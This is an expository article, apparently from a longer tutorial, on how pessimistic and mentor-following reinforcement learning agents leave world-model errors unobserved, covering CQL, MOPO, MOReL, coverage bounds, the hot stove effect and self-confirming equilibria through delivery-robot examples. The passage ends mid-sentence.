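# Pessimistic and mentor-following agents and the world-model errors they never observe

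## What are pessimistic and mentor-following agents, and how can their world models be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Most such agents learn by trial and error. This works well in video games but badly in hospitals, where errors can harm patients, so researchers have also designed more cautious agents. A pessimistic agent judges each action by a worst-case or penalised estimate of its results, so it mostly avoids actions it knows little about. A mentor-following agent copies a trusted human or program, or lets that mentor choose actions for it. Some agents are both pessimistic and mentor-following.

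Pessimism and mentor-following both keep an agent from acting on errors in its world model, and also keep it out of situations that would reveal those errors.

### A robot with two roads

A delivery robot leaves a depot every morning and can reach the town by a valley road or a hill road. Its log records 400 trips through the valley and 2 over the hill. The *state* is the situation in which the robot must choose, described by its location, cargo and battery level. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as taking the hill road. After each trip, the robot receives a numerical *reward*, here the share of parcels that arrived on time. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the valley road".

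The *value* of a policy is the reward it can expect to collect in the long run. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write it as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$, and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ makes later rewards count for less. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only rescales the sum, so that a robot earning 0.7 every day forever has a value of 0.7.

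The remaining symbol, $\nu$, is the *world model*, which the agent uses to predict the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. The robot doesn't know the true value of a policy. It can only calculate what the value would be if a given world model were right, and several models fit the data from two trips over the hill. Suppose the robot has three candidate models and weights each by its probability given the log.

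| World model | Weight | Value of always taking the valley road | Value of always taking the hill road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road: the hill road is as fast as the two trips suggest | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Traffic: the two trips fell on unusually quiet mornings | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Weak bridge: the next full load will bring down a bridge, and the robot with it | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0 |

The candidates agree about the valley because they have data from 400 trips there. Their disagreement about the hill is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and could be reduced with more. More driving would not remove the uncertainty that comes from day-to-day luck with traffic lights. Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Conservatism*.

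### Pessimism, optimism and neither

A robot that treats uncertainty neutrally would average over the table. The hill road averages 0.79 and the valley road 0.7, so the robot would take the hill road. This is an ordinary gamble with two roads, but a worse one with thousands of possible routes, because the route with the highest estimate is disproportionately likely to be one whose estimate is too high.

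Jiang and Xie (2025) show this with three slot-machine arms in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. One arm has had few pulls and, by luck, has the highest average payout. An agent that goes by averages picks that arm and loses heavily. If the agent instead picks the arm whose confidence interval has the highest lower end, it chooses a different one. That arm isn't the best of the three either, but it falls short of the best by no more than the uncertainty about the best arm's payout.

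When a learned world model overestimates a policy, so that the policy does well in the model and poorly in reality, researchers call it model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the true environment. The paper proves that this is close to unavoidable. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, then a model must rank all policies exactly as they rank in reality, treat them all as equal, or get some pair backwards. The problem remains even if only nearly optimal policies are considered.

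Small errors also add up over long horizons. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. Under a rough bound from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a model whose next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.001 could still misrank two policies whose values differ by up to about 10, though the real gap may be much smaller. The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not whether training will find it. But training searches for policies with high predicted value, so it tends to favor those the model overestimates.

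Pessimism is a defence against this. As a rule it reads: pick the policy whose worst expected return, over a set of plausible world models, is highest. Cohen and Hutter fix the set with a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The agent takes its most probable models, in order, until their weights add up to more than $\beta$, and calls that set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$. Then it follows

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

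At $\beta = 0.75$ the robot considers only the clear-road model and drives over the hill. At $\beta = 0.9$ it also considers the traffic model, which lowers the hill's worst case to 0.5, so it takes the valley. At $\beta = 0.95$ it considers the weak-bridge model as well, and the hill's worst case falls to 0. Practical methods such as CQL, MOPO and MOReL get a similar effect by penalizing whatever the data support poorly.

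*Optimism* uses the maximum instead of the minimum. The hill road then scores 0.9, so the robot tries it and finds out which model was right, but the trip may destroy it. Cohen and Hutter adapted their rule from an earlier optimistic agent, replacing optimism, which is meant to encourage exploration, with pessimism, which is meant to discourage novelty. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the optimist's difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent that has tried neither cannot tell which is which.

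Economists call the same attitude in people *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) describes the standard example, Daniel Ellsberg's urn. It holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black and yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that it is below one third and the second that it is above. Picking the bet with the better worst case does fit both, since the urn might contain no black balls or no yellow ones.

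### Where the data come from

Offline reinforcement learning algorithms, such as CQL, MOPO and MOReL, learn a policy from a fixed dataset, such as a record of what doctors, drivers or an older controller did. They have no new interaction with the environment during training. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the task as answering "what if" questions, because the policy must do something the record does not show in order to improve on the recorded behaviour. They treat exploration as outside the algorithm's scope. If the data never reach a rewarding region, the algorithm may have no way to discover it.

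Much then depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that a policy would visit. Jiang and Xie measure it by dividing how often the policy would visit each state and action by how often the data contain them, and taking the largest ratio. In the robot's log, 2 of 402 trips went over the hill, so the policy of always taking the hill road has a ratio of 201, while the valley policy has a ratio of almost exactly 1. Jiang and Xie's bound on the error of an estimated value grows with the square root of the ratio, so the bound is about 14 times as wide for the hill policy as for the valley policy. The ratio is infinite if the policy would visit a state and action that the data don't contain. Situations and actions that the data don't cover are called *off-distribution*.

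A pessimistic agent can also learn from its own actions, as ordinary trial-and-error agents do, but then its caution determines what it observes. Chen and colleagues describe this effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. If the cautious policy also gathers new data, most of those data come from regions that the model already predicts well.

The last source is a *mentor*, a human or trusted policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. *Deference* means handing over that choice, and the *trigger* is the rule or signal that determines when the agent does so. Plaut and colleagues propose that the agent ask for help in states unlike any it has met. The mentor can then steer the agent away from a bad action without the agent having to try it. Their agent sees which states it reaches, but it learns what to do there only from the mentor's answers.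 Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also learns from its own actions. It updates its world models on the observations and rewards that follow every action, whether the agent or the mentor chose it. A plain imitator that trains on recorded demonstrations also has the mentor's actions, but only as a fixed dataset, and it cannot ask for more. A mentor doesn't automatically fill the gap in the robot's log, because a mentor that also prefers the valley provides no data about the bridge.

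### Two ways for a world model to be wrong

An *unobserved error* is a false prediction about actions or situations that the agent never tries, so no observation contradicts it. Suppose one of the three models in the table is true. Every morning, the robot with $\beta = 0.9$ drives through the valley, where all three models predict the same thing. The robot updates its weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight only between models that make different predictions. So the weights will still be 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06 after another ten thousand trips.

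The error can go in either direction. If the hill road is clear, the robot undervalues a good action and gives up 0.2 of reward a day, and it cannot detect the loss from its log. In an extreme case from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) gave AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power, starting beliefs under which any departure from some arbitrary policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows the policy, it sees no evidence against that belief, and it departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it. AIXI maximises expected reward and is not pessimistic in the sense used here, so agents that are not pessimistic can also make this kind of error.

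If the bridge is weak, the robot overvalues a bad action. At $\beta = 0.9$ it has left the weak-bridge model out of its set, so the lowest value it considers for the hill is 0.5. This does no harm while the valley road is open, because the robot prefers that road's value of 0.7. When a landslide closes the valley road, the robot drives onto the bridge because 0.5 is higher than the value of staying at the depot.

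*Misspecification* is a different condition, in which none of the models the agent considers is the true one. For example, the valley road might cross a wooden bridge that wears down a little with every trip, while all the robot's models treat the road as unchanging. The models are then wrong about the road after 400 trips. Acting on the worst of the three models doesn't protect the robot, because none of them includes the danger of a worn bridge.

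Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, make the same distinction. Agents can hold wrong beliefs because experimenting reduces their payoff and they get little feedback, but an agent with a misspecified model can stay wrong even if it keeps experimenting forever. One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is actually an independent draw, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one. The instructor's models leave out this regression to the mean, so she attributes every change to the praise or the criticism. She concludes that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it, even though she regularly uses both and sees every result.

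*Realizability*, the assumption that the true environment or the true mentor is among the models the agent considers, rules out misspecification. (Theorists of offline learning also use the term for value functions.) Cohen and Hutter assume it for both the environment and the mentor. They point out that the assumption about the environment is innocuous if the class of models is large enough, such as all world models that a computer program could approximate. But nobody can carry out the Bayesian calculation for such a large class in general, and a class small enough to compute with is much less sure to include the true environment.

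The two faults need different repairs. One fully loaded trip over the hill, by the robot or by somebody else, would reveal the weak bridge. For the wearing bridge, more trips only shift probability among models that are all false, so someone has to supply a better model.

A cautious agent avoids the harm of acting on an error, but it also loses the chance to observe the error. Chen and colleagues distinguish between deciding which predictions an agent can safely use and deciding which unknown parts of the world deserve new data. Pessimism helps only with the first. A mentor who knows the hill could supply the missing information. But if the agent decides when to ask, it has to rely on its log, its current situation and a set of models that may agree with one another and still be wrong.

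## How do CQL, MOPO and MOReL keep an agent close to its data?

CQL, MOPO and MOReL all date from 2020 and fix the same problem. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, given only a fixed dataset, tends to settle on actions that look good because the data contain so little about them. This problem begins with a maximum in the algorithm's update rule.

### A maximum over untested estimates

Most of these algorithms learn a *Q-function*. $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. (From here on, values are plain discounted sums, without the rescaling factor $1-\gamma$.) For every recorded step from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

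$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Researchers call this update the *Bellman backup*. The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the log. The algorithm estimates the rest itself, taking the maximum over every action possible in $s'$, including those that nobody took there.

A second hypothetical delivery robot always drives from its depot to a junction where three streets lead into town. Its log holds 300 trips: 196 by the main street, 100 by the ring road and 4 by an alley. The average reward was 0.60 on the main street and 0.70 on the ring road, and both averages match the true values. The alley's true value is 0.50, but its four trips happened to average 0.90. The robot picks the street with the highest average, so it takes the alley and earns 0.50, when the ring road would have earned 0.70.

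The overestimate also spreads to earlier decisions. With no reward before the junction and $\gamma = 0.99$, the backup gives the drive to the junction a value of about 0.89, although the best street from there makes it worth only 0.69. If the robot could instead drive to another junction, correctly valued at 0.80, it would also make the wrong choice at this earlier point and drive to the overvalued junction.

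The alley corresponds to the lucky slot-machine arm in the first section. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calculates the size of the overestimate in a simple case. Suppose every action is worth zero, and each action's sample average scatters around zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in the log. The agent overestimates its chosen action by the largest of these random errors, which can come from an action that appears only once.

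*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) gave the name *extrapolation error* to unrealistic values for states and actions that the dataset doesn't cover. Missing data can cause this error, as can the slightly wrong frequencies that a finite log gives for random outcomes. Training also contributes because it puts most weight on situations that are common in the log, which may be rare under the new policy.

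Fujimoto and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents ran the same algorithm on the same growing dataset, but only one acted and collected the data. The other did much worse in every trial. When the dataset was instead a million steps from an expert, the learning agent soon drifted away from the expert's actions and its value estimates diverged. In the alley example, an agent that can act would correct such an overestimate by driving down the alley and earning 0.50. The paper points out that an agent learning from a fixed dataset never gets this correction.

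### CQL lowers the values of rare actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the loss that the Q-function minimises. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

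The squared term is the ordinary loss, which pulls each Q-value towards its Bellman target $y$, computed from the previous version of $Q$ and the dataset $\mathcal D$. The new part is the bracket multiplied by $\alpha$. Its first half lowers the values of actions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, which favours actions with high current Q-values. Its second half raises the values of actions that appear in the dataset. For an action with a high Q-value, the two effects largely cancel if the action is common in the dataset, but nearly all of the downward push remains if it is rare.

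At the junction the solution fits on one line. Fix $\mu$ at one third for each street, and write $\pi_\beta(a)$ for a street's share of the log. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

The bracket comes to −0.49 for the main street, 0 for the ring road and 24 for the alley.

| Street | Trips | True value | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ |
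|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 196 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | **0.72** |
| Ring road | 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| Alley | 4 | 0.50 | **0.90** | −0.30 | −5.10 |

The bold figures mark the robot's choice. Without a penalty, it takes the alley. With $\alpha$ between about 0.01 and 0.20, it takes the ring road, which is the best street. Above that, it takes the main street, only because most of the recorded trips went that way. In the full algorithm, $\mu$ changes with $Q$. In the main variant, where $\mu$ is proportional to $e^{Q}$, the alley's value falls less, to 0.11 and −0.81 at the two settings, but the robot makes the same choices.

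Kumar and colleagues prove that if the loss contains only the push downwards, and $\alpha$ is large enough, then with high probability every Q-value at a recorded state is a lower bound on the true value. If the loss also contains the push upwards, the bound holds only for the policy's average over actions, and only when $\mu$ matches the policy. At $\alpha = 0.25$, for example, the main street's Q-value of 0.72 is above its true value of 0.60, but a robot that picked streets at random would get a predicted value of −1.23, far below the true 0.60.

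The weaker bound is less pessimistic. On three datasets for the hopping robot, full CQL predicted returns that were 7 to 43 points too low, while the version with only the downward push was 23 to 157 points too low. A common alternative is to train an ensemble of Q-functions and use the lowest prediction. Even with 20 members, this overestimated returns by about 2,500 to 885,000.

The proof requires $\alpha$ to outweigh the sampling error, so $\alpha$ can be smaller when there is more data. It also assumes that every action has some data in every recorded state. If the log had no alley trips, nothing in the squared term would counter the penalty, which would push the alley's value down without limit. In a neural network, the alley shares weights with the other streets, which would slow the fall. The proofs cover lookup tables, linear functions and an idealised class of neural networks, but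 not deep networks in general.

Kumar and colleagues also show that CQL amounts to maximising the return estimated from the log, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour that produced the log. Before it is multiplied by $\alpha$, the penalty is 0.53 for always taking the main street, 2 for the ring road and 74 for the alley.

### MOPO charges for uncertain predictions

CQL learns values directly from the log, without a world model. MOPO and MOReL build a world model and train the policy inside it. This lets the policy try actions that the log doesn't contain, but it also risks the model exploitation described earlier.

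Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, whose title stands for model-based offline policy optimization, train several neural networks separately on the log. From a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and the reward, as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The algorithm then starts from recorded states and simulates a few steps at a time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps, but in the simulated ones it receives a reduced reward:

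$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is an estimate of how wrong the model may be, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty.

An identity justifies subtracting a penalty at every step. If we simulate a policy in the model and at each step subtract $\gamma$ times the amount by which the model overvalues the next state, the total is exactly the policy's true return. We can't compute that amount, because it depends on the true values. But if $u$ is at least as large as the error in the model's predicted probabilities for every state and action, then with a suitable $\lambda$ the penalised return never exceeds the true one, so a policy that does well under the penalty must also do well in reality.

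For rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theory sets $\lambda$ at 99, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities costs about as much as one whole step's reward. The practical algorithm departs from this. It has no guaranteed bound on the error, so it takes

$$u(s,a) = \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F$$

where $\Sigma_i$ is the spread that network $i$ predicts. So $u$ is the largest predicted spread in the ensemble, and the distance between the networks' mean predictions plays no part in it. Yu and colleagues intend it to reflect both random variation and lack of data. They state that it has no theoretical guarantee, and the user sets $\lambda$ by hand.

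Suppose the largest predicted spread is 0.05 for the ring road and 0.30 for the alley. With $\lambda = 1$, the ring road scores 0.65 and the alley 0.60, so the robot takes the ring road. If the networks had predicted a spread of only 0.10 for the alley, it would have scored 0.80 and the robot would have taken it instead.

### MOReL ends the simulation

*MOReL* (model-based offline reinforcement learning; Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides state-action pairs into *known* and *unknown*. In the paper's theory, a pair is known if the algorithm can guarantee that its model is accurate there, and unknown otherwise. The model may therefore be accurate at an unknown pair, and a known pair need not appear in the log if the model generalises to it reliably.

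The practical detector uses four networks trained on the same log, with different starting weights and the data in different orders. It measures the largest gap between any two of their predictions,

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert_2$$

and marks the pair as unknown if the gap exceeds a threshold that the user tunes. Say the networks predict 20, 21, 21 and 22 minutes for the ring road, and 12, 13, 14 and 31 for the alley. With a threshold of 5 minutes, the ring road is known and the alley unknown.

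When the simulated robot enters the alley, it moves to an artificial state called HALT and stays there, receiving a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total is about −100. HALT exists only in the simulation, so the real robot relies on a policy that has learned to avoid alleys.

Kidambi and colleagues compared this with planning in an unprotected model. At its best, the unprotected version did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on three of the four simulated robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. MOReL's learning curves were nearly monotonic, and its predicted value never rose far above the true value.

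A policy trained with MOPO can accept the penalty for one or two uncertain steps and then return to states the data covers, while a simulated robot that enters an unknown region under MOReL cannot return. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a framework that can combine MOReL's halting, MOPO's penalty and the policy update of a related method, COMBO. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the halting state but gives it a reward of zero, which deters the agent only where continuing would bring a total reward above zero.

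### Why one well-covered policy is enough

Jin and colleagues reduce pessimism to subtracting a confidence width $\Gamma$ from the estimated value of an action, where an optimistic agent would add it. The width must be large enough that, with high probability, the error of the estimate is no larger than $\Gamma$ for any state or action.

With $\Gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$ at the junction, the widths are 0.07 for the main street, 0.10 for the ring road and 0.50 for the alley. This leaves scores of 0.53, 0.60 and 0.40, so the robot takes the ring road.

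The limit on this rule's losses, stated earlier for the slot machines, has a short proof. Write $\hat a$ for the chosen action, $a^*$ for the best one, $v$ for true values and $\hat v$ for estimates. Then

$$v(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat v(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat v(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\;\ge\;v(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The first and last steps hold because each action's estimate is off by no more than its width. The middle step holds because the agent chose the action with the highest score. The loss is therefore at most twice the width of the best action, which is 0.20 here, regardless of the width of the chosen action.

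An agent that simply picks the action with the highest estimate lacks this protection. Its loss can reach $\Gamma(a^*) + \Gamma(\hat a)$, and $\hat a$ might be any action, including one with hardly any data. With the alley, that bound is 0.60. Pessimism makes it harmless to know little about bad actions, but knowing little about the best action can still cause a loss, because a wide interval can push its score below that of a worse action.

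The same holds for decisions in sequence. Jiang and Xie give an identity that shows why: the error in a policy's estimated value depends only on errors at the states and actions that this policy itself visits. Jin and colleagues split an agent's shortfall into overestimates along the path it chose and underestimates along the best path (plus a term that vanishes if the agent always picks its highest-scoring action). Subtracting honest widths removes the overestimates, and the shortfall is at most

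$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the average runs over the path of the best policy $\pi^*$.

This changes what the dataset has to contain. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes *all-policy coverage*, where the data cover whatever any policy might visit, from *single-policy coverage*, where they cover what one policy visits. All-policy coverage is hard to achieve in Go, for example, because almost every position and move is reachable under some policy, so the data would have to include nearly all of them. At the junction, the coverage ratio from the first section is 3 for the ring road and 75 for the alley. A guarantee for all policies has to allow for the 75, but a guarantee for the best policy needs only the 3 and would still hold if the four alley trips were deleted from the log.

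*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses the coverage ratio to bound the shortfall in problems small enough for a lookup table. Ignoring logarithms, the shortfall is at most about $\sqrt{H^4 S C^*/n}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $n$ the number of recorded episodes and $C^*$ the coverage ratio of the best policy. If $C^*$ doubles, keeping the same bound requires twice as many episodes. The bound is smaller by a factor of $H$ than the earlier one for VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds), another algorithm of this kind. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups MOPO with VI-LCB, since both subtract a penalty, and MOReL with methods that cut off whatever they classify as unknown.

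Yu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for idealised MOPO that compares it with any policy. The model should be fairly accurate along the path of the policy that produced the log, so MOPO should do nearly as well as that policy or better.

The bound on MOReL's loss depends on how soon the best policy would reach an unknown state-action pair. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that values lie between −100 and 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$, and there is unlimited data from the same source. The bound is then 73 if the best policy first reaches an unknown pair at step 100, and about 1.3 if it first does so at step 500. In experiments consistent with this, Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on two datasets of equal size for a simulated running robot. It scored about 6,000 with data from a partly trained policy and about 2,700 with data from random actions.

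Covering one good policy isn't sufficient on its own. Jin and colleagues can construct honest widths for *linear* problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, but a typical neural network has no such widths. Che's survey of known results lists single-policy coverage as enough in linear problems, but it isn't enough if the only other assumption is that the agent's class of value functions contains the right one for a single policy. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the ratio is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions, because an offline agent cannot add to its coverage.

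### The first benchmark results

The original papers tested their methods mostly on simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison over 12 datasets, MOReL averaged 64, CQL 55 and MOPO 37. SAC, a standard algorithm with no protection against extrapolation error, averaged 4. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never very reliable. For example, CQL's score on one hopping-robot dataset is 58.0 in its own paper and 86.6 in the MOReL comparison.

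MOPO did best when the task required behavior outside the data. Yu and colleagues gave it recordings of a robot that had learned to run, and rewarded it for jumping. Its total reward was about 4,000, compared with about 1,800 for the best recording. But on a hopping-robot dataset that included expert data, MOPO scored 24 and plain imitation scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also describes MOPO as often failing to reach expert-level performance when the data contain it.

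### What happens to an error outside the data

Suppose the four alley trips were typical and the alley really is worth 0.90. The log is the same, so the calculations above don't change. CQL at $\alpha = 0.05$ still values the alley at −0.30, the confidence-width rule at 0.40 and MOPO at 0.60, and MOReL still sends the simulated robot to HALT. The robot takes the ring road and gets 0.20 less on every trip than it would in the alley. None of the methods measures what the alley is actually like, and the low values reflect how little the log contains about it.

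CQL's penalty lowers the values of rare actions, but only at states in the log. If the robot reaches a junction it has never recorded, training has not directly penalised any of the streets there. Any caution it shows there must come from how the network generalises.

MOPO and MOReL can penalise new states as well as new actions, but only if the ensemble's output shows that data are missing. MOPO needs at least one network to predict a wide spread, and MOReL needs at least two to disagree. All the networks learn from the same log and usually have the same design, so they can make the same mistake. If all four model the alley as a short ring road, their predictions agree, MOReL marks the alley as known, and the policy can use it at whatever reward they predict. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that, without reliable uncertainty estimates outside the data distribution, a policy may behave unpredictably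 in a situation it has never encountered.

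## Why does avoiding untested actions leave false beliefs standing?

The robot at the junction could stay wrong about the alley forever, because it could only learn that the alley is a good street by driving down it. Psychologists and economists have studied the same problem in people and firms for decades. Their results help explain which errors persist and to what extent caution causes them.

### The hot stove effect

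Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a similar *hot stove effect* in learning. A learner that repeats whatever has worked becomes biased against options, especially risky and new ones, that at first happened to look worse than they are.

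Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance. An agent tries it once, then a second and final time only if its average reward so far is positive.

| First payoff | Second payoff | Probability | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 | none | 1/2 | −1 |

The expected estimate is −0.25, although the true mean is 0. The agent averaged its payoffs correctly, so the bias comes entirely from its decision to stop. It stops after an unlucky first payoff, which leaves its estimate at −1. If the first payoff is lucky, the agent tries again, and the second payoff lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.5 on average.

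Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias appears whenever a learner takes fewer samples after a worse start, even if it never avoids the option completely. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it isn't. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. This happens because the first two payoffs make up a sixth of the final average after a good start but two thirds of it after a bad one. With a standard deviation of 5 the bias is five times as large, which helps to explain why risky options are underestimated most. This milder bias fades as the learner takes more samples, but an agent that has stopped sampling gets no such correction.

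Bayesian learners, which take the size of their sample into account, avoid only part of the problem. Denrell shows that their beliefs are right on average across many options. But if the options' values and the payoffs both follow bell curves, more than half of the learners end up with a belief below the average value. This happens because learners whose beliefs start high gather more data, and many of those beliefs fall, while fewer of the low beliefs rise because the learners who hold them gather less.

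*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a similar effect in ε-greedy, a standard algorithm that usually takes the action with the best average payoff so far and occasionally takes a random one. If the random choices slowly become rarer, the algorithm ends up almost always choosing a guaranteed payoff over risky alternatives that are no better on average, even though it wasn't programmed to avoid risk.

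Denrell and March found that learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory weakens the hot stove effect. But it also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad.

Overestimates can survive too, because an agent tests one only if it is high enough to change what the agent does. The delivery robot in the first section overestimates the weak bridge but never crosses it while the valley road is open.

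### Beliefs that an agent's own actions confirm

Economists have a name for the point at which this kind of learning comes to rest. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, as Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. They may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. (Pierpaolo Battigalli had proposed the idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium".)

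The definition also works for one agent in a fixed environment. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, use a version with two conditions. Write $\nu^*$ for the true environment, $w(\nu)$ for the weight that the agent gives to world model $\nu$, and $F(a,\nu)$ for the probabilities of the outcomes of action $a$ under $\nu$. An action $a^*$ and a set of weights $w$ are self-confirming if

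$$F(a^*,\nu)=F(a^*,\nu^*)\ \text{ whenever } w(\nu)>0, \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^*\in\arg\max_a V(a,w)$$

The first condition means that every model the agent still believes possible predicts the results of $a^*$ correctly. The second means that $a^*$ has the highest value by the agent's own standard, which may be an average, a worst case or something in between. The agent therefore has no reason to change its action, and the action produces no evidence to change its beliefs. Such a belief is a *self-confirming belief*, whether or not it is true. (Berk-Nash equilibrium, the concept that Esponda and Pouzo use, loosens the first condition so that the models need only fit the observations as well as possible.)

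The delivery robot with $\beta = 0.9$ satisfies both conditions on the valley road, even if the hill road is clear and therefore better. A robot that averages over the same models would take the hill road and learn whether it is clear.

### Why pessimism adds places to get stuck

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this comparison in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*. As players become more averse to ambiguity, the set of self-confirming equilibria can grow but never shrink.

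Their main example is a game in which a player chooses between a fixed payment and two games of matching pennies against strangers. In matching pennies, the player calls heads or tails and does better if the stranger makes the same call. The fixed payment is $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.5, and is set at 1.2 here. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, and the high-stakes game pays 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the strangers call heads half the time, the low-stakes game is worth 1.5 on average and the high-stakes game is worth 2.

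A player that keeps choosing one option learns what it is worth, but learns nothing about the strangers in a game it doesn't play.

| The player has settled on | Value it has learned | Best alternative, by average | Best alternative, by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | 1.2 | at least 2 | 1 |
| Low-stakes game | 1.5 | at least 2 | 1.2 |
| High-stakes game | 2 | between 1.5 and 2 | 1.2 |

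A player that maximizes its expected payoff can settle only on the high-stakes game. Whatever it believes about the strangers there, it must give at least one of the two calls a 50% or better chance of winning 4, so that call has an expected payoff of at least 2. The player therefore leaves the other two options.

A player that chooses by the worst case can get stuck on any of the three options. If it has always taken the fixed payment, it knows nothing about the strangers in either game. They might always make the opposite call, which would leave it with 0 in the high-stakes game and 1 in the low-stakes game, both less than the fixed payment of 1.2. If it has settled on the low-stakes game, it knows from experience that this game is worth 1.5, while the worst case in the high-stakes game is still 0. Compared with playing the high-stakes game, it loses 0.8 a round by staying with the fixed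 payment, or 0.5 by staying with the low-stakes game. It doesn't discover this loss because it never plays the high-stakes game.

For attitudes in between, Battigalli and colleagues use the *smooth ambiguity* criterion:

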